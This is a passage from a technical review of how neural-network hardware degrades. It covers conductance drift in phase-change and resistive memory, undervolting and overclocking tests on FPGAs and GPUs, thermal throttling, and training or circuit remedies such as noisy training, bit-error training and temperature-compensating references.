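Le Gallo and colleagues measured drift on a chip that does its own multiplying and adding. They wrote random weights to all 64 of its cores and sent each core 2,048 random inputs. They then calculated which weights would best explain the outputs. This method separates errors in the weights from errors in the surrounding circuits.

Even after rescaling, the weight errors grew steadily with time, while the other errors shrank slightly. Le Gallo and colleagues attribute the decrease to the falling currents, which use a smaller part of the converter's range. With one cell per weight, the chip was about as precise as a digital circuit with 3-bit (eight-level) weights. With up to two cells per weight, its precision was between 3 and 4 bits.

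These measurements track the multiplication error over time, not the answers of a complete network. Those answers need to be checked individually because an average score can hide changes. When the same chip wrote captions for photographs, its average score was almost identical to the software version's, but some captions differed, for better or worse. Similarly, the fall in accuracy from 93.75% to 92.6% on Joshi and colleagues' chip shows only that the flip rate was at least 1.15%.

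### Language models and DNA sequencing

The longest of the hardware tests lasted 30 days and used ALBERT, a language model. In *Demonstration of Transformer-Based ALBERT Model on a 14nm Analog AI Inference Chip* (2025), researchers stored its 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million phase-change cells. ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, so an error in one weight affects the calculation 12 times. On seven language tasks, average accuracy was 1.8% below that of the software version. Drift then lowered accuracy by roughly 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced this loss to less than 1%.

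Drift also affects Dorado Fast, a network that turns the raw signal from a sequencing device into DNA letters. *CiMBA* (2025) reports an accuracy loss of more than 7%, both in a simulation of about 11 days and with weights measured on real phase-change cells over one day. Computing the first layer digitally cut the loss to 4.17%, and a network redesigned for analogue hardware lost 1.96%. Periodically rewriting the original weights also solves the problem, so the redesign mainly allows more time between rewrites.

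The evidence for much larger language models comes from simulation. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, its average score on a set of benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 74.4% in exact arithmetic. The simulation also includes writing errors, read noise and the coarse converters, so drift causes only part of this drop.

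Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the loss without retraining. Part of their method deals with unusually large weights, which force all the others into a small part of the conductance range. If the largest weight is 2.5, a typical one is 0.1 and the range is 25 microsiemens, the typical weight is stored as 1 microsiemens, and a drift of 0.5 microsiemens changes it by half. If the largest weight were 1.0, the typical one would be stored as 2.5 microsiemens, and the same drift would change it by a fifth. Their method mixes the weights mathematically before writing them, which spreads out the large values, and digital logic reverses the mixing afterwards. The mixing and a second step, which computes the constant part of each input digitally, together raised Phi-4's score to 72.2%.

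Mixing the weights cannot correct a loss that all the cells share, so Karfakis and Gupta still apply a single scaling factor for phase-change memory, as Joshi and colleagues did.

How a language model generates text also affects how well it tolerates wrong weights. Most models produce one word or word fragment at a time and cannot revise it. Diffusion language models fill in a whole passage over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that diffusion models lose accuracy more gradually when analogue hardware disturbs the weights, because they fix each word later, when more of the context is clear, and not because noise averages out between rounds. The advantage may therefore extend to drift, which averaging could not correct because drifted weights stay wrong from one round to the next.

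### Resistive memory at higher temperatures

In resistive memory, heat makes the conducting filaments change faster. Shim, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured this on a 90-nanometre test chip in *Impact of Multilevel Retention Characteristics on RRAM based DNN Inference Engine*. They set cells to four evenly spaced levels of conductance and followed them for up to 80,000 seconds (22 hours) at 25, 55, 85 and 120 °C, with about 70 to 98 cells for each level and temperature.

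The average conductance fell with time, fastest at the two middle levels, where the filament is weaker and less stable. The spread between cells also grew, especially at the lower of these two levels. Heat sped up both changes.

Such drift does more harm in a neural network than in ordinary data storage. If the levels are 1 unit apart, a storage cell that has lost 0.05 units still reads correctly because its original level is the nearest one. But when a neural network adds up a column of 100 such cells, the total is wrong by 5 units.

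Shim and colleagues put the measured changes into a simulation of ResNet-18, another image network, on CIFAR-10. With 4-bit weights, each stored in two cells, accuracy dropped significantly at 55 °C or above. The fall in average conductance alone caused a large drop, and the growing spread made it worse. Networks with 1-bit or 2-bit weights were less accurate at the start but lost less accuracy. The 1-bit version avoids the unstable middle levels by using only the lowest and highest.

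The simulation kept the converter's reference levels fixed. Shim and colleagues suggest that reference columns made of the same cells could correct the average drift, but not the fluctuations of individual cells. Even so, 55 °C is not extreme for a chip, since the unheated BrainScaleS-2 chip in the laboratory was only 15 °C cooler.

Resistive memories drift in different ways. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model from IBM's simulation software in which the average conductance rises with time instead of falling. The rise and the spread both grow with the logarithm of time. The average rise is the same number of microsiemens for every cell, so it cancels when a design subtracts the conductance of one cell in a pair from that of the other, but the spread does not. A correction designed for a memory whose conductance falls could therefore worsen the errors in one whose conductance rises, or the reverse.

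### Leaking charge and rewriting

Rizzo and colleagues monitored the Pisa chip for a week at 20 °C as charge leaked from its memory cells. The weights lost about 0.1 bits of precision per day, or about 0.7 bits over the week, which means their typical error grew by a factor of about 1.6. Classification accuracy fell by about 3% over the same week. Leakage would probably be faster at 60 °C, the top of the chip's temperature range, but Rizzo and colleagues did not report a retention test at that temperature.

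Rewriting brings the weights back close to their targets and restores accuracy, so Rizzo and colleagues propose doing it every week. The writing pulses last between 0.1 and 20 milliseconds. This is practical for their small chip, because its 512 cells take about five minutes at 30 pulses of 20 milliseconds per cell. A million cells, written one at a time at that pace, would take the whole week, so a larger chip would need to write many cells at once or use shorter pulses.

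A product that rewrites its own weights also needs a digital copy of them and a way to check the result. The alternative is to slow the leak with a thicker insulating layer. The layer on this chip is 7 nanometres thick, and Rizzo and colleagues expect about 10 nanometres to give the retention that industrial products need, but that would require a different manufacturing process.

### Phase-change cells that drift less

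Researchers at IBM and partner institutes have recently reduced drift in the phase-change cell itself. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes cells with a film of phase-change material about 5 nanometres thick on an even thinner layer of carbon. As in earlier projected cells, the carbon carries most of the reading current past the glass. In the new design, the carbon connects continuously to the phase-change material, and the cell remains compact.

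In the fully glassy state, the drift exponent was up to 20 times lower than in a conventional cell. One version of the design had a median exponent of 0.006 across 64 cells. With a reference time of 20 seconds, a cell with that exponent keeps 95% of its conductance after a day and 92% after a year, compared with 66% and 49% at an exponent of 0.05.

The carbon layer also makes the cells less sensitive to temperature. The glassy material alone has an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts, so warming it from 30 to 60 °C would multiply its conductance by 2.7. The average activation energy of 27 complete cells was close to the carbon layer's 0.10 electronvolts, which corresponds to a factor of 1.4. Cells at two different levels held steady at 85 °C.

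The lowest exponents come from the fully glassy state, where the carbon carries the most current. A neural network stores many of its weights in partly glassy states, which drift more, but less than they do in the best conventional material. In multiplication tests on a small array, the cells reached more than 5 bits of precision, compared with 3 to 4 bits for typical analogue memories. Syed and colleagues did not run a neural network on the array, so the effect on a network's answers after months of use is still unknown.

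### Predicting years from days

Drift in a phase-change chip slows down with time, so a one-day test reveals more about the chip's long-term behavior than its length suggests. The age of the weights grows by a similar factor from 25 seconds to one day (about 3,500) as from one day to ten years (about 3,650). If the drift equation holds throughout, the average cell loses about the same percentage of its remaining conductance in both periods.

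The errors that rescaling cannot remove would also grow slowly. In the earlier example, a cell with an exponent 0.02 below average was 33% too high after a year. It would be 39% too high after ten years, so most of the error would appear in the first year. But the equation describes only the relaxation of the glass, and a day at room temperature may be too short to reveal a slower process that eventually becomes more important.

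Engineers try to reveal slow processes by heating the chip, a method called accelerated ageing. It assumes that the rate of change is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the activation energy of the process and T is the absolute temperature. One hour at the test temperature then stands for

exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

hours at the temperature of use. The result depends heavily on E, as the following calculation shows for a 1,000-hour test at 85 °C and a product that runs at 30 °C.

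| Activation energy | Speed-up | Time at 30 °C that the test represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6 times | 8 months |
| 0.5 eV | 19 times | 2.2 years |
| 0.7 eV | 61 times | 7 years |
| 1.0 eV | 357 times | 41 years |

Engineers find the activation energy, E, by measuring the rate at several temperatures and fitting a line. Shim and colleagues did this for each of their four levels, and they attribute the instability of the middle levels to a low E. Heat therefore speeds up drift less in the middle levels than in more stable levels with a higher E. An engineer who used a single high value of E for the whole chip would overestimate how much the test had aged the middle levels. Because those levels drift the most, the chip would look better in the test than after years of real use.

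The method also assumes that the same process dominates at both temperatures. In phase-change cells, heat speeds up the relaxation of the glass, which lowers conductance. Above about 77 °C, heat can also make the glass crystallise, which raises conductance. At 85 °C the two effects may partly cancel, so the cells could look more stable than they would be at 30 °C, where the glass relaxes but barely crystallises.

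Even a correct value of E applies only to ageing while the cells are not in use. Shim and colleagues mention a separate problem, read disturb, in which reading a cell changes its conductance. A network in use reads its cells with every calculation, perhaps billions of times over the life of a product, whereas a retention test may read them only a few dozen times.

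## Voltage and clock tests on digital chips

A digital chip stores its weights as bits, which do not drift, and it gives identical outputs every time inside its guardband. Engineers therefore test where the guardband ends. They run a network at the normal voltage and clock speed and save its outputs. Then they lower the supply voltage in steps of about 5 to 10 millivolts, or raise the clock speed, until the chip stops responding. At each step they run the same inputs again and compare the new outputs with the saved ones, bit by bit where possible.

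The lowest safe voltage is the lowest one at which the network keeps its full accuracy, and the crash voltage is the one below which the chip stops working. Some studies also record the voltage at which the first wrong bit appears, which can be higher than the voltage at which accuracy first drops.

The test program has to keep working while the chip fails. *Always-On 674uW @ 4GOP/s Error Resilient Binary Neural Networks* (2020) reports bit errors measured in the memory of a 22-nanometre chip. The experimenters ran their test program from a separate memory that had no errors at any voltage they tried.

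### Image networks on three FPGA boards

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a digital chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. Some FPGA boards also let users set the supply voltage, which makes them convenient for voltage tests. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) tested five image networks on three boards of the same model, the Xilinx ZCU102. They lowered the supply voltage of the logic that does the arithmetic from its normal 850 millivolts and averaged ten runs at each voltage.

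Accuracy stayed the same down to an average of 570 millivolts, a third below the normal voltage. It then fell quickly until the answers were close to random at around 540 millivolts, and below that the boards stopped responding. Removing the 280-millivolt guardband gave 2.6 times as much computation per watt, and lowering the voltage another 30 millivolts added a further 43%.

The lowest safe voltage varied by 31 millivolts among the three boards, and the crash voltage by 18 millivolts. A voltage that just preserves accuracy on the best board is therefore 31 millivolts too low for the worst one, which could then give nearly random answers or crash. Three boards are too few to show how much the limit varies across a production run.

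The safe limit differed little between networks, but ResNet-50 and Inception were more vulnerable below it. Salami and colleagues link this to the two networks' large number of parameters. These networks also chose among 1,000 classes, while the others had 2 or 10, so the harder task may explain part of the difference.

Slowing the clock restored the lost accuracy. The boards normally ran at 333 megahertz. To give accurate answers, they had to slow to 250 megahertz at 545 to 560 millivolts, and to 200 megahertz at 540 millivolts. This is good evidence that the errors came from late signals, because a slower clock gives every signal more time to arrive. At 200 megahertz the boards did 30% less work per second, and the extra gain in computation per watt shrank from 43% to 25%.

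### Weights in low-voltage memory

Other experiments risked corrupting the weights themselves. In *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2020) stored a digit-recognition network with about 1.5 million weights in the on-chip memory of four older FPGA boards and lowered only that memory's supply voltage, normally 1 volt.

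On average, no bits went wrong over the first 405 millivolts of voltage reduction. Over the next 20 millivolts a few did, but accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy began to fall below about 575 millivolts, and the boards crashed at about 535. Just before the crash, the worst board had 335 wrong bits per megabit and had lost 3.46 points of accuracy, while the best had 37 and had lost 0.28 points.

A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the errors in that 20-millivolt range. They had already changed the stored network and may have flipped some of its answers.

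The wrong bits were also very unevenly spread. On one board, more than 90% of them were in 1.8% of the memory blocks, so a simulation that flips bits independently would not reproduce the pattern.

This clustering makes error correction less effective. *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman, 2019) tested the memory's built-in error-correcting code, which can repair one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. At the crash voltage, it could repair just over 90% of the faults and detect another 7%, leaving up to 3% undetected. If the same number of wrong bits had been scattered at random, only about 2% of the faulty words would have contained more than one. The code still reduced the share of digits the network misclassified at the crash voltage from 6.15% to 3.12%, compared with 2.56% at the normal voltage.

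In the same experiments, the fault rates of two boards of the same model differed by a factor of 4.1. Bits that failed at one voltage also failed at every lower voltage, as circuit theory predicts.

In *MATIC*, Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017) report a much larger loss of accuracy on a 65-nanometre chip they built for neural networks. Its weight memory, rated for 0.9 volts, began to make errors at 0.53 volts. At 0.50 volts, 28% of the memory cells failed, and an ordinary network misclassified 70.7% of digits, up from 9.4%. The chip kept answering with that many cells failing, whereas the FPGA boards crashed while fewer than 0.1% of their memory bits were wrong, so an early crash can protect users from much worse answers.

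Large networks keep most of their weights in memory outside the processor, and this memory can also fail at low voltage. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) reports the first bit flips in one such memory at 0.97 volts.

### A graphics processor at 0.81 volts

In August 2026, Omidi and colleagues reported a very different result on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor. They kept its clock at 1,980 megahertz and lowered the voltage from 1.031 volts in steps of 6 millivolts, down to the lowest voltage at which the processor stayed stable. That was 0.806 volts, 22% below normal, for two of their three networks and 0.837 volts for the third.

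To collect enough errors to measure, the researchers multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times at the low voltage and compared the results bit by bit with those at the normal voltage. The processor stores each number in 32 bits. Of these, 8 form the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and 23 form the mantissa, which holds its digits. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, mostly among its low-order bits. Flipping the lowest bit changes a number by at most about one part in eight million. A trained network was almost exactly as accurate at the low voltage as at the normal one.

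Omidi and colleagues then trained networks at the low voltage to see whether the small errors could be useful. They used three image networks (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3) and two image sets (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10). They trained each network at both voltages from the same starting weights, first in the ordinary way and then with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. They then ran all the networks at the normal voltage and attacked them with images that an algorithm had altered in up to 100 small steps to cause mistakes.

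The networks trained at low voltage resisted these attacks better in every comparison, including after adversarial training, and their advantage tended to grow with the strength of the attack. Lowering the voltage also cut power by 34% to 39%. Because the finished networks ran at the normal voltage, random errors during use cannot explain their resistance. Omidi and colleagues suggest that small errors during training either push the network towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes or help because the errors resemble the attacks. Adding similar errors in software, at the normal voltage, would help show whether the bit flips cause the improvement.

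The evidence comes from one graphics processor and fairly small networks, and Omidi and colleagues call it preliminary. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, a deeper network, perhaps because its many layers absorb small errors before they reach the output. The gain may therefore be even smaller in the much larger networks now in common use.

### Why the platforms disagree

| Hardware and task | Normal voltage | Accuracy falls below | Lowest voltage tested | Result at the lowest voltage |
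|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA logic, five image networks | 0.85 V | 0.57 V | 0.54 V | Nearly random answers |
| FPGA memory, digits | 1.00 V | 0.575 V | 0.535 V | 0.28 to 3.46 points lost |
| 65-nanometre chip's memory, digits | 0.90 V | about 0.53 V | 0.46 V | 84% of answers wrong |
| RTX 3090, image networks | 1.031 V | No clear fall | 0.806 V | Accuracy nearly unchanged |

Much of the difference depends on which bits are wrong. FPGA accelerators usually add integers, and late carries in integer addition mostly corrupt the most significant bits. The error pattern that Xie and colleagues calculated agrees with earlier measurements on chips. *READ* (2023) adds that each output of an image network needs thousands of multiply-accumulates, and a late signal in any of them can corrupt the output. If an output needs 4,608 multiply-accumulates and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a timing error,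 4.5% of outputs will contain at least one error. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is 37%. This helps explain why accuracy on the FPGA boards collapsed within a few tens of millivolts.

On the RTX 3090, by contrast, most errors were too small to matter. One likely reason is that multiplying two floating-point numbers requires a long calculation for the mantissa but only a short addition for the exponent. Late signals should therefore affect the mantissa first.

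The experimenters also lowered the voltage further on some platforms than on others. The logic on the ZCU102 boards ran at up to 36% below its normal voltage and the memory on the older FPGA boards at up to about 46% below, compared with 22% for the RTX 3090. Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues (2020), in *Exceeding Conservative Limits*, report guardbands of 9% to 20% on older Nvidia graphics processors. If the RTX 3090 is similar, it ran only slightly beyond its guardband, where errors are rare.

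On many graphics processors, users cannot set the voltage directly. In *On the Impact of Device-Level Techniques on Energy-Efficiency of Neural Network Accelerators*, Nabavinejad and Salami (2021) ran two image networks on an Nvidia Tesla P40, whose driver lets users choose the clock speed but sets the voltage automatically. Accuracy was the same at every clock speed from 544 to 1,531 megahertz because the driver always kept the chip inside its guardband. *Improving Energy Saving of One-sided Matrix Decompositions on CPU-GPU Heterogeneous Systems* (2023) describes a Linux driver that does not let users set or read the core voltage directly. A test through such a driver shows that the maker's settings are safe, but not how close they are to failure.

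A chip may also crash before its arithmetic errors become measurable if its control logic and arithmetic circuits share a power supply. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) describes this problem on a Xilinx ZCU104, a board similar to the ZCU102. The software controlling the neural network crashed frequently between 0.660 and 0.648 volts. The experimenters attributed the crashes to a power supply shared by the processor and the accelerator, and had to inject artificial errors into the accelerator to continue their study.

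In *VeSGA*, Tahmasivand, Poursiami and colleagues (2026) separated gradually worsening arithmetic errors from control-logic hangs in a November 2026 test on another ZCU104. Their classifier represents each input as a vector of 8,192 numbers computed by majority votes among bits, so a few wrong bits do little harm. It is not a neural network. At 0.65 volts, the lowest setting the board allowed, every output still matched the normal one exactly. They then kept the voltage there and raised the clock from its normal 187.5 megahertz. The first errors appeared at 214 megahertz, with no loss of accuracy. At 230 megahertz, one of the six processing units gave mostly wrong bits, yet accuracy stayed within its usual range on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, the control logic that hands out work hung. At 250 megahertz, the chip hung on every dataset, and the experimenters had to reload its circuit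 design to recover.

These two studies also show that the lowest safe voltage depends on more than the chip model. One ZCU104 crashed frequently near 0.65 volts, while another, running a different circuit, worked perfectly at about that voltage.

### Sudden failure and gradual shifts

The heated BrainScaleS-2 chip that Summ and colleagues tested had no comparable range over which its answers stayed identical. As it warmed, its gain fell and its neurons' errors shifted, with no single temperature at which it failed. A few tests across the temperature range can reveal much of this gradual change. But a digital chip can pass every test down to 0.57 volts and give nearly random answers at 0.54, so tests at widely spaced voltages may miss the failure.

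A digital chip has a safe voltage range, and its owner can stay well inside it. The range needs to be wide because the supply voltage is never quite steady. On the older graphics processors that Papadimitriou and colleagues discuss, about 70 millivolts of the safety margin, or guardband, covers manufacturing variation and about 20 covers temperature. That leaves about 100 millivolts for brief dips caused by the running program. On a 32-core server processor with all its cores busy, these dips reached 55 to 65 millivolts. That is about twice the gap between the lowest voltage that gives full accuracy and the voltage that causes a crash on the ZCU102 boards. A voltage that is safe with a light workload may therefore fail when the rest of the chip is busy.

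### Temperature and voltage together

Only a few of these tests vary temperature as well as voltage. Salami and colleagues changed the fan speed on their ZCU102 boards to run GoogleNet, one of the five image networks, at 34 to 52 °C. Below the safe voltage, the network was more accurate when the chip was warmer. At 50 °C and 565 millivolts, slightly below the average safe limit, it lost almost no accuracy. This agrees with circuit theory, in which heat can speed up transistors at low voltage.

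Papadimitriou and colleagues also describe a test of FPGA memory in a heat chamber. On one board, a rise of 30 °C cut the fault rate to less than a third. At 50 °C, that board had 156% more faults than a board of another model, but at 80 °C it had 11.6% fewer. A maker who ranked boards by quality at one temperature could therefore get the order wrong for another.

Kim and colleagues tested a wider temperature range, from −15 to 90 °C. Their chip repeatedly checks some of its weakest memory cells and adjusts the voltage to keep them just above the point of failure. It set a higher voltage in the cold and a lower one in the heat, so a fixed voltage would have to be high enough for the coldest conditions.

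An undervolted chip may therefore be at greatest risk of errors during a cold start in winter. The FPGA results all come from 34 °C or above, so they do not show how much accuracy a network would lose in such a start.

Inside the guardband, temperature should not change a network's answers. Nabavinejad and Salami saw no relation between temperature and accuracy on the Tesla P40, even though the chip ran hotter at higher clock speeds.

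### Late answers from an overheated chip

Heat can still slow a digital chip that runs at its normal voltage. Most modern processors measure their own temperature and slow their clocks when they get too hot, which is called thermal throttling. A slower clock gives signals more time to arrive, so the answers stay correct but come later.

In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) measured the effect of heat on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on it for 150 minutes in a chamber at 48 °C. After 22 minutes the chip reached 98.6 °C and began to slow its graphics processor, at first by only 6.7% and later by more. From 45 minutes onwards, the wait for the first piece of an answer was 2.43 times as long, and each later piece took 11% longer. The clocks did not recover until they restarted the computer.

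Cooling and the choice of processor greatly affect whether a device slows down as it heats up. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports long runs of a model that answers questions about images. On a Raspberry Pi's main processor, throttling began after 14 to 17 minutes, and the model eventually produced text about 24% more slowly. A separate neural-network chip running the model in the same surroundings stayed at 53 to 55 °C and did not slow down. A ten-minute speed test would have missed the slowdown.

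Late answers are much easier to detect than wrong ones, because software can use a timer, but they can be just as harmful in a machine that moves. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 1 metre while its camera network takes 50 milliseconds to process an image. If the network processes 24% fewer images per second, the car travels 1.3 metres before each answer.

How much throttling matters therefore depends on the deadline. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) simulates a robot that can switch between a large vision network and ones that need less computation. When the deadline equalled the large network's typical running time, avoiding throttling reduced the number of late answers. With 25% more time, a controller that responded only to delays gave more accurate on-time results than one that also acted to keep the chip cool. The running times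 came from an Apple M5 chip that never throttled in the tests, so the simulation used an assumed slowdown from heat.

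## Comparisons of ways to make networks tolerate changing conditions

Engineers can make a network more tolerant of changing conditions by training it differently, by correcting the circuit, or, if they cannot alter the network, by adding something around it. Readers can compare these remedies by asking whether each one requires measuring every chip, deals with systematic error as well as noise, works under conditions not covered by training or calibration, and helps the worst chips, not only the average.

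### Noisy training with a varying noise level

Noisy training prepares a network for random errors, but the engineer has to choose the noise strength in advance. Klein points out that the noise strength on a real analogue chip changes with temperature, voltage and age, and differs between chips.

Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, simulated what happens when a network is trained with noise of one strength and used with noise of another. They added Gaussian noise to the activations of image networks at strengths from 0.1 to 3.0, the range earlier work had reported for analogue hardware. A network trained at a strength of 1.0 did well when the noise in use was equally strong, but did worse than better-matched networks when the noise was weaker or stronger.

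Their remedy draws the noise strength itself at random. For each training image, the software picks a strength σ_var from a bell curve, then draws the noise x for each activation at that strength:

σ_var ~ N(α·σ_train, θ), x ~ N(0, σ_var).

Here σ_train is the noise measured on the chip, α·σ_train is the average strength of the noise added in training, and θ is the spread of that strength. Wang and colleagues found that α = 0.45 and θ ≈ 0.4·σ_train worked well. With these values and a σ_train of 1.0, most training images get less noise than the chip produces, but about one in twelve gets more.

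Each network's score was the area under its curve of accuracy against noise strength, as a percentage of the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve came from training a separate network for each noise strength. A score of 100% would mean that a single network was as accurate at every strength as the network trained for that strength.

| Noise assumed in training | Score, fixed noise level | Score, varying noise level |
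|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.5 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| 2.1 | 83.7% | 97.0% |

These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In their summary, Wang and colleagues report improvements from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Those figures are also scores of this kind, not accuracies. The method adds no training time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the assumed noise level was at most 0.4 points lower than with ordinary noisy training. The method helps little on quiet chips, where a network trained at a strength of 0.1 is rarely exposed to anything close to 3.0.

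All the noise in these tests averaged zero and changed with every calculation, unlike the systematic errors that probably limited the method's gain on the heated BrainScaleS-2 chip.

### Training for a whole temperature range

Training a network at several temperatures one after another can make it forget the earlier ones. *ThRIve* demonstrates this in simulations of resistive memory, where a network retrained at five noise levels in turn, each representing a temperature, did worse at the cool end than one trained without noise. Changing the order of the levels changed the temperatures at which the network did poorly.

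*Temperature-Resilient RRAM-Based In-Memory Computing for DNN Inference* reduces the forgetting by using each trained network as the teacher for the next. It also fits separate normalisation constants for some of the higher temperatures. *ThRIve* tested this method at temperatures between those used in training and found that accuracy was still uneven.

*ThRIve* instead uses a search program to choose which noise levels to train on, aiming to improve the worst result across the range. It also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of correction weights, which the chip keeps in ordinary digital memory that heat hardly affects. For a layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs, the corrections are two 1,200 × 100 tables with 240,000 values in total, compared with 1.44 million original weights.

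In simulations at 50 temperatures from 27 to 127 °C, average accuracy stayed within 2% of the noise-free level, and accuracy at different temperatures varied by less than 2% of the average. A design that stored all the weights in digital memory would be just as robust, but its energy use multiplied by its running time would be up to 5.4 times higher.

Few of the other training studies report results for so many conditions that the network wasn't trained on. But *ThRIve* simulates heat as random weight changes that average zero, whereas heating a real array shifts most of its weights in the same direction. The simulated results are therefore more relevant to a chip whose circuits already remove that shared shift.

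### Training with bit errors

For digital chips with low-voltage memory, Stutz and colleagues combined a more robust number format, a limit on the size of the weights, and training with random bit errors.

The number format matters because the harm from a flipped top bit grows with the range that the format covers. If one range covers the whole network, a flip in a layer of small weights can produce a value far larger than the layer's other weights. Flipping 0.05% of the bits in a network with a single range raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 86.0%. With a separate range for each layer, the error rose only from 4.4% to 5.5%. A test at full voltage would hardly distinguish the two formats. In a 4-bit network with capped weights, rounding weights to the nearest step instead of always down cut the error at the same bit error rate from 90.4% to 5.8%.

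The next table gives the percentage of images that 8-bit networks misclassified. Each figure after a ± sign is the standard deviation over 50 random patterns of bad bits.

| Training | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust number format | 4.3 | 11.3 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 6.0 | 68.7 ± 9.2 |
| Also capped weights | 4.8 | 7.0 ± 0.2 | 8.9 ± 0.5 | 12.2 ± 1.3 |
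| Also random bit errors | 4.9 | 6.4 ± 0.2 | 7.4 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.4 |

Capping the weights brings most of the improvement, and it works best when the network is also trained to be highly confident in its answers. When Stutz and colleagues relaxed the confidence requirement for a network with a slightly looser cap, the network's error at a 1% bit error rate rose from 13.1% to 29.4%.

Each pattern of bad bits represents a different chip or memory array, so the shrinking standard deviations matter as much as the averages. At a 1% bit error rate, a chip two standard deviations worse than average would misclassify about 44% of images with the robust format alone and about 8% with all three changes.

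A network can be trained around the bad bits measured on a particular chip, as Kim and colleagues did for their 65-nanometre chip, but raising the voltage could then make its answers worse. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern in which 2.5% of the bits were wrong, and it misclassified 7.9% of images with that pattern. When they reduced the bit error rate to 1%, as a higher voltage would, the network misclassified 14.1%, even though the remaining bad bits had all been in the training pattern. It had probably come to rely on the errors that were removed. With other random patterns in which 2.5% of the bits were wrong, a similar network misclassified 61.6% of images.

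Training on random errors avoids this dependence and needs no measurements of individual chips. Stutz and colleagues tested it with error patterns measured on two real memory chips. With the first chip's errors, the network misclassified 7.0% of images when 0.86% of bits were wrong and 9.4% when 2.75% were wrong. With errors from the second chip, where the bad bits lined up in columns, it misclassified 9.0% when 1.08% of bits were wrong. They estimate that a chip can save about 20% of its memory energy this way while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The method handles wrong bits in stored weights but does not address late signals in the arithmetic.

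### Training on a detailed model of the chip

IBM's *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* trains a network normally, then retrains it on a simulated phase-change array with systematic errors as well as noise: writing errors, drift, read noise, voltage loss along the wires and converters of limited range. The simulation uses typical values and no data from any particular chip, so engineers can write the same trained network to every chip.

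The study compared 11 networks of 0.3 to 108 million parameters with and without this retraining. The table shows the percentage test error for four of them. Times are measured from when the weights were written.

| Network and task | Exact arithmetic | Not retrained, 1 hour | Not retrained, 1 year | Retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, 10 classes | 5.8 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
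| ResNet-18, 1,000 classes | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.0 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 classes | 25.6 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
| Speech recognition | 14.1 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.5 |

After an hour, five of the 11 retrained networks were within 1% of their original accuracy, on a scale where random guessing counts as zero. After a year, only two were. Networks for speech and text kept much more of their accuracy than large image networks did.

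The researchers then made one flaw at a time worse until the typical multiplication error rose from 15% to 20%. Flaws that added noise to an array's inputs or outputs, such as coarse converters, did far more harm than flaws in the weights that caused the same multiplication error. The error caused by flawed weights shrinks when the signal is weak, but noise at the output does not. A designer who adds noise only to the weights during training may therefore prepare the network for the less harmful kind of error.

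The type of defect also made a large difference. Even the least robust network tolerated 0.27% of cells being stuck at zero conductance, but 0.02% being stuck at maximum conductance noticeably reduced the accuracy of some large image networks.

### Circuits that remove the temperature shift

A circuit can cancel a shift in the weights before it affects the network. The read-voltage correction on the Pisa chip works this way, and *TRIM* (Monga, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to arrays that multiply with resistors. The current through a resistor depends on the difference between the input voltage and a reference voltage that stands for zero. Suppose this difference is 0.20 volts and heat raises the resistance by 5%. Lowering the reference by 0.01 volts increases the difference to 0.21 volts, which restores the current.

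One design uses a small circuit to produce a reference voltage that falls by itself as the chip warms, so the chip needs no look-up table. In measurements on a 65-nanometre column, accuracy recovered by 100% from −20 to 60 °C, which presumably means it returned to its room-temperature level, not that every answer was correct. Multiply-accumulate accuracy improved by 91.3%. The circuit adds 2% to the area and less than 0.02% to the power. It corrects first-order effects, meaning changes proportional to the change in temperature.

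Singh, Numan and colleagues (2024), in *On-chip Built-In Self-Calibration of Thermal Variations*, adjust the weights instead. Their circuit stores each weight as a 7-bit number in digital memory, and the number sets the strength of a network of resistors. The chip corrects itself in four steps:

1. A sensor detects that the temperature has moved at least 7.5 °C from 27 °C.
2. The chip switches off every multiplying unit except one and runs that unit through all its possible weights.
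3. It compares the outputs with reference values recorded at 27 °C and stores the necessary corrections in a table.
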